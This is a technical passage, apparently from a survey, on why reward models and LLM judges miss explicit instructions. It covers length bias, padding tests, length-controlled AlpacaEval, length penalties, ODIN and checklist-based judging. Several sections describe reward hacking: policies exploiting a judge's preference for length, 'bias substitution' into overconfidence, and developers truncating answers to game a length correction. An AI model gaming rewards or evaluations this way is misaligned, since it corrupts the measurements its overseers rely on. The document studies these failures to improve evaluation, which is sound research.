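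A reward model may miss a constraint because of its training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RRM* that standard training can't properly separate preferences that depend on the prompt from features such as length and format. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so a model can greatly reduce its loss by learning what good answers generally look like.

Newer reward models are far better at detecting when an answer belongs to a different prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer under its own prompt and four random ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, scored 99% of answers highest under their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. Its scores fell by an average of 3.2 standard deviations under the random prompts and 2.2 under prompts for a related task.

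The same model does much worse when all the answers are on topic and the right one depends only on the user's demands. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each task in different styles, and then a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right on 70.0% of pairs, the highest score among 24 configurations. When choosing among all four answers, it picked the right one 49.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li worded the same prompt in three ways, it ranked the four answers in the same order across the wordings only 58% of the time.

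*RMGAP* closely resembles Contrast Instructions but doesn't replicate it, so the gap between 53.6% and 70.0% doesn't measure progress. Its demands are mostly soft constraints, and there is no human score, so some of the 30-point shortfall may come from prompts that don't clearly favor one answer. Even so, the gap between one model's scores of 99% and 70% fits the RewardBench 2 results, where the leading reward model also handled relevance much better than explicit constraints.

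Models also judge more accurately when the demand is stated as a criterion. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built pairs of answers whose correct order depends on an added sentence. For one pair, the sentence says that an essay defending pineapple on pizza should either use nutritional and historical facts or discuss the economics of the food industry. A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral was right 51.0% of the time without the added sentence and 86.7% with it. With the sentence, GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1%, and people reached 97.0% on a sample of 100. When a description of the user's situation replaced the explicit criterion, the Mistral model fell to 74.9% and GPT-4 Turbo to 74.8%. These models are old, and the items, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, were meant to be easy to judge once the criterion was known.

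Pitis and colleagues then retrained the Mistral model on data that included similar reversing pairs. Its score on the explicit criteria rose to 98.5%, though the test items came from the same source as the training pairs. On an independent dataset, its score rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. Because they changed the training data and measured the result, this is the best evidence here that training on too few pairs in which the instruction decides the winner makes a reward model less responsive to instructions.

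### Noise in preference labels

Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between people choosing the better of two answers. As a rough model, suppose each annotator independently picks the right answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and agreement of 65% implies that p is about 0.77. Nearly a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

Random errors on this scale weaken a preference but don't reverse it. If 77% of labels favor the compliant answer, a reward model that fits them exactly scores that answer log(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2, higher. It would learn the opposite preference only if most labels favored the violating answer, as would happen if annotators went by appearance and seldom checked the constraint. If the tidy list with a missing 4 won 60% of such comparisons, the model would score it about 0.4 higher.

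Agreement rates can't show whether annotators check each constraint, because people may disagree over taste after checking everything carefully, or agree because they all missed the same violation. Unchecked constraints are therefore a plausible cause of reward model errors, but agreement rates don't establish that they are. It would take little effort to test this directly by running verifiers over an existing preference dataset, finding the pairs in which exactly one answer complies, and counting how often the annotators chose that answer.

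### Counting and spelling

A language model receives each token, often a whole word, as a set of numbers that doesn't spell out the letters, so it can check whether "tree" contains an "e" only if it has learned how that token is spelled. Counting is hard because the model has to keep a running total across the whole text. A judge that reasons in writing can number the items as it lists them, but a typical reward model outputs its score without writing anything first.

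Tokenization is a natural explanation for QwQ-32B's trouble with keywords and length in the VerIF experiments, but low scores on those constraints don't prove it. A tester can check by showing the judge "t r e e" instead of "tree", which usually puts each letter in its own token, or, when there is a word limit, by numbering the words in the answer. If the judge then evaluates the constraint correctly, its earlier mistake was probably in checking the constraint rather than overlooking it. Tokenization is unlikely to explain the failure in the sorting example, where the judge only has to compare a few short numbers separated by commas.

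### Habits of good form

Suppose a user asks to keep duplicates, and a judge prefers a plain "1, 2, 4" to a plain "1, 2, 4, 4". A bias toward longer answers can't be the reason, because the rejected answer is longer. The judge may have learned to prefer lists without duplicates.

Models that write answers have habits like this. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, contains 1,012 questions whose instructions go against the conventions of training data. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a numbered list, a bulleted list or several paragraphs. On the English questions about unconventional formatting, GPT-5 scored 72.7%, Claude 4 Opus 47.5% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct 16.0%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 57.9% and the non-reasoning version 21.7%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. With only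 41 English questions of this type, each score has a margin of error of up to 15 points.

Formatting failures are the most convincing evidence of habit, since writing advice as one paragraph takes no special skill. Other categories also test ability. For example, an instruction to put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third requires counting. Not every convention is hard to break, and the non-reasoning Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.4% on writing code without comments.

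The benchmark doesn't show that judges have the same habits. Its LLM judge initially agreed with human experts on 88% of answers. That rose to 98% after the researchers chose a separate judge for each type of instruction, adjusted the templates and added explanations and examples. They don't report whether the early mistakes favored conventional answers, as we would expect if the judge had those habits.

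Pitis and colleagues provide better evidence about graders. They added a request for bad examples to real chatbot prompts and told the models to rate poor answers higher. The Mistral reward model had agreed with people's original preferences 77.6% of the time. With the added request it still agreed 64.8% of the time, whereas a model following the request should have agreed well below 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, so it mostly did reverse its ratings. Some 2024 graders therefore kept rewarding general quality despite explicit instructions not to. That is broader than a bias against repeated numbers, which needs its own test. One option is to ask for an exact copy of "1, 2, 4, 4". If a judge still prefers "1, 2, 4", it can't be misunderstanding the word "duplicates", because the request doesn't use it.

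### Looking inside a reward model

All these tests change the input and measure how the score changes. Interpretability research instead examines the model's internal activity. For example, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can then look for features that tend to be active when the model makes a particular kind of error.

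*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the method to reward models whose preferences reverse under small changes to the answers. In some tests, the researchers added a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse answer, or a warning of possible harm to the better one, using whichever wording reversed the preference most strongly. Such a reversal shows that irrelevant text in an answer can sway the score. It is only indirect evidence about constraints, because the tests change the answer while the instruction stays the same.

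The pairs with reversed instructions would suit this method. A researcher could record which features change between "keep duplicates" and "remove duplicates", then switch those features off. If the score gap then no longer changed with the instruction, but the model still graded other prompts normally, those features would be part of how the model processes the constraint. A correlation between a feature and wrong verdicts would not show this, since the feature might only reflect something that violating answers share, such as a heading.

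## Measuring and removing the preference for longer answers

When a judge prefers an answer that breaks an instruction, length is one of the first things to check. The violating answer is longer in both running examples, and the effect is easy to measure because a program can count words.

### How a reward model comes to favor length

The preference starts in the training data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer in a dataset was the longer one. It was longer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in Stack Exchange data, where users' votes decided which answer was better, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made preferences.

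The preference data favor longer answers only slightly. A reward model that learned only the preference in the WebGPT data would score the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher. But the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained learned a much stronger preference for length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD.

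The likely reason is that length is easier to learn than most of what makes an answer good. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. When the model came to score one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, and this was also true for most of the pairs where the model was confidently wrong. The WebGPT reward model was right on only 61.5% of test pairs, so it had learned little else that could outweigh length.

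Optimization then exploits the preference. Reinforcement learning against these reward models increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the extra reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain remained. On RLCD it was 27% and on Stack Exchange 53%. (The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.)

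They also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only how close an answer is to a target length L:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Models trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% with real reward models. The language models that judged these comparisons may favor length themselves, but that can't fully explain the wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers than training did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time, so training for length evidently changed something besides length.

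These experiments all used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the numbers don't describe current models. They also didn't test whether LLM judges acquire the same preference. Judges could acquire it indirectly, since developers usually train general models on human preferences before anyone uses them as judges.

### When the extra text is the violation

In the sorting example, a judge could in principle separate length from compliance, because the heading and explanation break no rule and someone could add them to the correct list just as easily. In the single-question example, the second and third questions make the answer longer and look more generous, but they also violate the user's instruction.

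Suppose a judge's preference depends on only two things. Compliance adds 1.0 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and length adds 0.9 times the natural log of the length ratio. (These numbers are invented.) If the violating answer wins with probability P, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = -1.0 + 0.9 \,\ln\frac{\text{length of violating answer}}{\text{length of compliant answer}}$$

| Length of the violating answer | Chance that it wins |
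|---|---|
| Same as the compliant one | 27% |
| Twice as long | 41% |
| Three times as long | 50% |
| Four times as long | 56% |
| Eight times as long | 70% |

If the single question has 15 words and the three annotated questions have 60, the violating answer wins 56% of the time. Compliance still has a substantial effect on this judge's choices, so it would probably do well on a test with answers of equal length. In best-of-N, a reward model with the same weights would pick the violating answer every time, because that answer's score is 0.25 higher.

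Length bias lowers a judge's accuracy only when complying makes an answer shorter. It helps when the user asks for at least 300 words, or for a list with every duplicate kept. A length-biased judge can therefore get a respectable average on a benchmark that mixes minimum and maximum requirements. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of requirement would reveal the bias.

### Padding an answer with empty text

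The most direct test for length bias is to lengthen an answer without improving it and see whether the judge prefers the longer version. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* introduced a version of this test in 2023. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so that every point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three judged identical answers to be a tie, so they weren't choosing at random.

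GPT-4 could still have had a length bias despite its good result, because repetition is easy to notice and less obvious ways of adding length could still raise its ratings. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), GPT-4-Turbo rated debaters more highly as their assigned length rose from 100 to 300 words.

Newer tests use subtler padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

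| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers might be due to chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges could have favored it, but this wouldn't explain Llama's score.

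These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges seem to do better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It counts a bias only if it changes more than five verdicts in 100 beyond chance. By this standard, none of the five had a verbosity bias, but one of the two older judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) did. The newer judges still had other biases. Averaged over all twelve of the paper's tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, slightly more than GPT-4o.

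*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found very little verbosity bias. All 21 judges in its audit scored below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini scored the highest. These figures aren't directly comparable with Soumik's, which come from pairs written specifically to isolate length.

Padding tests don't show that current judges can be trusted to enforce "one question only", because they measure whether a judge rewards words that add nothing. The two extra book-club questions do add something, so a judge could ignore repetition and still reward them. The book-club case is a harder test, closer to LLMBar's attractive but wrong answers.

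Which answer to pad depends on what the test is for. Padding one of two equally good answers, as Soumik did, measures the preference for length by itself. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instead pads only the worse answer, to about 1.5 times its original length, using a prompt that allows redundant phrasing and restatement but no new facts or arguments. This shows how often length reverses a correct verdict. The length set in PreferenceHack, a benchmark from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), similarly lengthens factually wrong answers. For tests in several languages, *BabelJudge* (2026) offers a simpler method of appending repeated sentences. This doesn't require a model to write the padding, but judges will detect the padding more easily.

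Padding should also keep the formatting unchanged. In Soumik's experiments, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. If the padded version also gains bullet points, the test can't separate a preference for length from a preference for markdown.

### Comparing answers of similar length

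When the answers already exist, a tester can compare only pairs of similar length. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) did this for two systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. On computer science questions, one system won 57.4% of all comparisons but 50.0% of those where the answers differed in length by at most 200 characters. On materials science questions, its win rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%.

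This suggests that the advantage in computer science came from length, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the matched pairs runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, which includes the original 57.4%. Stricter matching discards more data.

Another option is to keep all the pairs and split them by which answer is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

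$$\text{LB} = \text{accuracy when the right answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

A positive score indicates a preference for longer answers, and a negative score indicates a preference for shorter ones. The measure requires no new answers, so it is easy to add to any benchmark with labeled pairs. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, so a gap between them doesn't prove that length caused the errors.

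### Regression and length-controlled AlpacaEval

A regression uses pairs of every length and estimates the effect of length alongside other factors. In the invented example, a tester could use labeled pairs to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from compliance and the log of the length ratio. With enough data, the fitted weights would be about 1.0 for compliance and 0.9 for the log of the length ratio. With the length term set to zero, the regression predicts that the judge would choose the compliant answer 73% of the time when both answers are the same length.

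The regression can separate the effects of compliance and length only if the length ratio varies between pairs. If every violating answer is four times as long as its compliant partner, the regression can estimate only the combined effect, a 0.25 advantage for the violating answer. Weights of 1.0 on compliance and 0.9 on length would fit as well as weights of 0 and 0.18, which describe a judge that ignores the constraint. The tester needs some pairs in which the compliant answer is longer.

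The best-known use of regression is in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily developers could raise a model's score. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

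Their correction predicts the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on instruction x as

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The θ terms represent how good each model is overall. In the middle term, ℓ is an answer's length, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for one model than for another. Once the regression is fitted, the researchers drop the length term and average the remaining prediction over all instructions.

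After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. With so few models, this is only weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.07).

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones alone. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ during fitting reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. A simpler correction, averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was much more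 vulnerable to the same trick.

AlpacaEval's regression has no term for whether a response follows instructions. If a model wins by asking three questions where the user wanted one, the correction removes some of the reward for the extra words, but nothing penalizes the violation. The correction also adjusts a model's average score, so it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

### Brevity constraints as a direct test

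A test for explicit constraints should include cases where the longer answer breaks the instruction. Reversing the instruction, as in the earlier tests, creates such a case if one version calls for a short answer and the other for a long one. In the book club example, the two instructions could be "Give me one question and nothing else" and "Give me three questions, each with a comment".

With the invented weights and a length ratio of four, the results would be

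| Instruction | Compliant answer | Log-odds that it wins | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question and nothing else | Short | 1.0 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 44% |
| Three questions with comments | Long | 1.0 + 1.25 = 2.25 | 90% |

The two separate figures are more informative than their average of 67%, which looks like the score of a mediocre judge. The weight on compliance is half the sum of the two log-odds, or 1.0, and the advantage from length is half their difference, or 1.25. Two instructions are therefore enough to separate the effects, provided that the judge finds both equally easy to check. This is a reason to use a count of questions instead of a word limit, since a judge that can't count words will make errors unrelated to length bias.

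Natural violations shouldn't be hard to collect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 judges on a set of brevity constraints, and the encouraging padding results don't cover this case.

### Penalizing length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. This needs no new data and takes one line of code, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.9 times the log of the length ratio would cancel the bias exactly, and a smaller one would leave some of it in place. A penalty of 2.0 times the log would create a bias against length, and an answer that correctly gave the three annotated questions requested would then win only 37% of the time against an answer with a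 single question. The right size also differs between reward models and can change as the model being trained writes different answers.

Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with a length penalty. On two of their three datasets, training failed to raise the reward. On the third, RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary training. The language models judging the comparisons may have marked the shorter answers down for their length, so the real loss in quality could be smaller.

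Penalizing length can have less visible drawbacks. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2 in 2025, and subtracted λ points of reward per 100 tokens. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty they tried, each averaged over four runs.

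| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers by a sixth, and the model became more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

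Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that training stops raising the reward through length and starts raising it through some other feature, here confidence. They point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the loss of accuracy than for this explanation. Accuracy may also fall because shorter answers leave the model less room to work out the facts.

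### Separating length from quality in the reward model

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model itself instead of correcting the score afterwards. The model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum is trained to predict which answer people preferred. Additional loss terms push the length output towards a high correlation with the number of tokens and the quality output towards zero correlation. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses only the quality score.

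Accuracy on held-out preferences fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the Kendall correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues then used ODIN to train Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model. At similar answer lengths, both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the resulting model's answers to those of models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The students compared answers to only 60 prompts in each group.

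ODIN's accuracy still depended heavily on which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Right answer is longer | Right answer is shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 points |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 points |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them less than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, and these accuracies imply that ODIN chose it in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation between ODIN's reward and length could still be near zero because Chen and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts when they calculated it. As Landesberg's results showed, a pooled correlation can differ from the one among answers to the same prompt.

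Lamparth and colleagues found the same weakness in a more recent correction, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them did so more strongly than they had originally favored either longer or shorter ones. On grade-school math problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction, and one reward model's best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

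Correcting a reward model for length bias can make its scores correlate more strongly with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between score and length for reward models on RewardBench 2. Its correction made no significant difference to two of the models and raised the highest correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. These correlations don't prove bias, since some of the longer answers may deserve their higher scores.

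Any correction should therefore be tested on answers to the same prompt, and in use as well as on a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction will help, because the outcome also depends on what the model being trained tends to write. They recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting models, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. They surveyed 30 published methods, and none had enough reported evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

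### Balancing the training data

If long answers win too often in the training data, a developer can discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length and did this within each group. They also tried adding pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt, a method that doesn't target length. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and answer length.

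| Dataset | Ordinary data | Balanced by length | Off-topic pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80.0%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. Part of the loss is probably harmless, because a reward model that relies less on length will lose accuracy wherever length predicts the better answer. Balancing also leaves less training data. On RLCD, it barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, so having the longer and shorter answers win equally often in the training data is not always enough to remove the preference for length.

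The effect on the final model was inconsistent too. On Stack Exchange, training with the balanced reward model shortened answers from 257 tokens to 148, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons with the longer ones. On RLCD, the shorter answers won only 44%.

Adding off-topic pairs lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. An off-topic answer can be long and fluent, so the reward model must use the prompt to reject it. This result fits the earlier evidence that reward models rely too little on the instruction. But adding these pairs reduced the correlation less than balancing did on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, and models trained on the resulting rewards still wrote longer answers than before training.

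Changing the judge's prompt is easier than any of this, but Soumik found no prompting method that reliably reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

People often want the detail in a longer answer. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because people in the data they analyzed also tended to prefer longer answers. Soumik's experiments include 25 pairs that each match a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges correctly chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A strong enough length penalty would have reversed those verdicts.

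The objection applies to regression as well. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length, but a model may write more because it has more to report. Removing the effect of length then removes some of the quality. The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that the uncorrected judge gave length more weight than people do, which is a reason to reduce its influence but not to eliminate it. (Arena voters may also overvalue length, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they may respond to surface features.)

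No general correction can resolve this, because the right amount of detail depends on what the user wants, which an explicit constraint often makes clear. A response with three questions and comments is wrong for a user who asked for one question and nothing else, even if the extra questions are good. If the user asked for three questions with comments, a judge is wrong to mark the same response down for length.

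Some constraints aren't about length. "Keep duplicates" doesn't forbid an explanation of how sorting works, and some users would welcome one. Correcting for length would reduce the explanation's influence but wouldn't help the judge notice a missing 4.

Correcting for length can do harm when the constraint is about length. Suppose the user sets a limit of 20 words, and one answer has 18 words and the other has 60. The first answer should win entirely because of its length, but a length-controlled comparison removes the effect of length.

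## Correcting the judge with code checks, checklists and retraining

A developer can have constraints checked directly, which correcting for length can't do, and should start with the easiest and most reliable changes. The first is to send every hard constraint to a verifier. The developer can then turn the rest of the instruction into a checklist, have the judge answer each item, and choose a rule for combining the results. That choice can change which answer wins. If the judge still makes too many errors on labeled test items, the developer should try a stronger model before retraining the current one.

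### Sending hard constraints to a program

The VerIF experiments tested this division of labor on pairs of answers in which one broke a hard constraint or a soft one. Code had already beaten the reasoning model QwQ-32B on the hard constraints, but on the soft ones the order reversed:

| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
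| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Code probably did badly on soft constraints because a program that can't assess style usually gives both answers the same result. The combined method did best because it used each checker where it was stronger, though it still failed on 42% of the pairs. Newer judges would probably narrow the gap on hard constraints, but a program takes so little compute to run that even a small gain is worth having.

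Peng and colleagues also trained a model, TULU 3 SFT, on verdicts from each kind of checker. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 81.7% when QwQ-32B checked every constraint, and to 84.5% when code checked the hard ones instead. With code alone, its IFEval score reached 74.7% and its CFBench score fell from 63% to 59%. Code alone left 78% of the constraints, the soft ones, unchecked, and this evidently did more harm than having a judge check hard constraints such as word counts. The extra 2.8 points from adding code could be chance on a test of 541 prompts, although the combined method also led by two or three points on the other two benchmarks in the comparison.

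Language models can write the verifiers too. Qwen2.5-72B wrote those for VerIF's training data, and a manual check found almost no errors, but they only covered length, format and keywords. Verifiers can be wrong even on simple tasks. In the sorting example, a verifier that looks for the exact text "1, 2, 4, 4" would reject "[1, 2, 4, 4]", "1, 2, 4 and 4" and a list with one number per line, all of which are correct. One that extracts every number from the answer would accept all three but reject a correct answer that starts with "Here are your 4 numbers:", because of the extra 4. It helps to test a verifier on a dozen correct answers in different layouts and a few wrong ones before relying on it.

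*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced a training method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which handles unreliable verifiers differently, by averaging the program's result with the judge's score for the same checklist item. In one example, the user wanted a sentence translated into Spanish, and one reply was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100 out of 100 and the judge gave it 0, so its final score was 50.

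Averaging also weakens a verifier that is right. If the verifier detects the missing 4 and returns 0, but the judge gives the item 90, the item still scores 45. This may be why verifiers had mixed effects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with them satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of cases on FollowBench, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 73.8% when trained without them. On format constraints, where verifiers ought to help most, it did better without them (68.7% against 64.0%). It is safer to let a well-tested verifier overrule the judge and to leave out one that fails its tests.

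### Writing the checklist

The simplest way to get a checklist is to have a language model extract it from the instruction. RLCF uses a more elaborate method. Four small models answer the instruction, then a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, lists the ways an answer could fail and rates the importance of each item from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the checklists by hand on 50 instructions and preferred RLCF's for 56% of them and the extracted ones for 38%. Models trained with RLCF's checklists also did better on IFEval and FollowBench, though not on InFoBench.

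To test whether the checklist itself helped, they had the same judge rank pairs of answers with and without one, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of rankings. They did the same with rankings from two reward models.

| Source of the rankings | IFEval, whole prompt correct (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% |
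| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% |
| Judge with a checklist and programs (RLCF) | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% |

Without a checklist, training on the judge's rankings made the model slightly worse on all three tests, but with one the model improved clearly on two and held steady on the third. The programs also helped, but most of the gain on FollowBench came from the checklist, since the model scored 73.8% there without the programs. A checklist captures only part of general preference, which is what AlpacaEval measures. The model trained on the Skywork reward model's rankings did better there, winning 44.8% of comparisons, compared with 36.2% for RLCF.

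A generated checklist can omit a requirement or invent one. If the sorting checklist covers only ascending order, "1, 2, 4" gets full marks despite the missing 4. If it also includes an item for explaining how sorting works, the polished answer with the missing 4 beats the correct one.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of checklists written by human experts, then compared the checklists it generated for other prompts with expert ones. Training raised its F1 score from 0.639 to 0.790. This score combines the share of generated items that experts also listed with the share of expert items that the model found. If both shares were 0.79, the model would miss one or two items from a seven-item expert checklist and add about as many that no expert wrote. Some of the additions may be reasonable, since experts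 can also overlook things.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, many with a worse answer that looks attractive, and had experts write a checklist for each pair from the instruction alone. Even leading models judged considerably less accurately with model-written checklists than with the experts' checklists. A team can measure this gap on its own prompts with a method from *Rubricon* (2026), which scores the same answers with both kinds of checklist and correlates the results. Teams can usually afford to have people correct every checklist for a fixed test set.

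### When a checklist makes the judge worse

*Beyond Rubrics* reports that generated checklists often lower a judge's overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, while improving its accuracy on explicit constraints. Each judge wrote its own checklist from the prompt before choosing among four answers.

| Judge | Explicit constraints, no checklist | With checklist | Average of five subjects, no checklist | With checklist |
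|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 34.7% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 46.7% | 46.7% | 67.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 56.7% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 63.3% | 67.8% | 77.2% | 75.8% |

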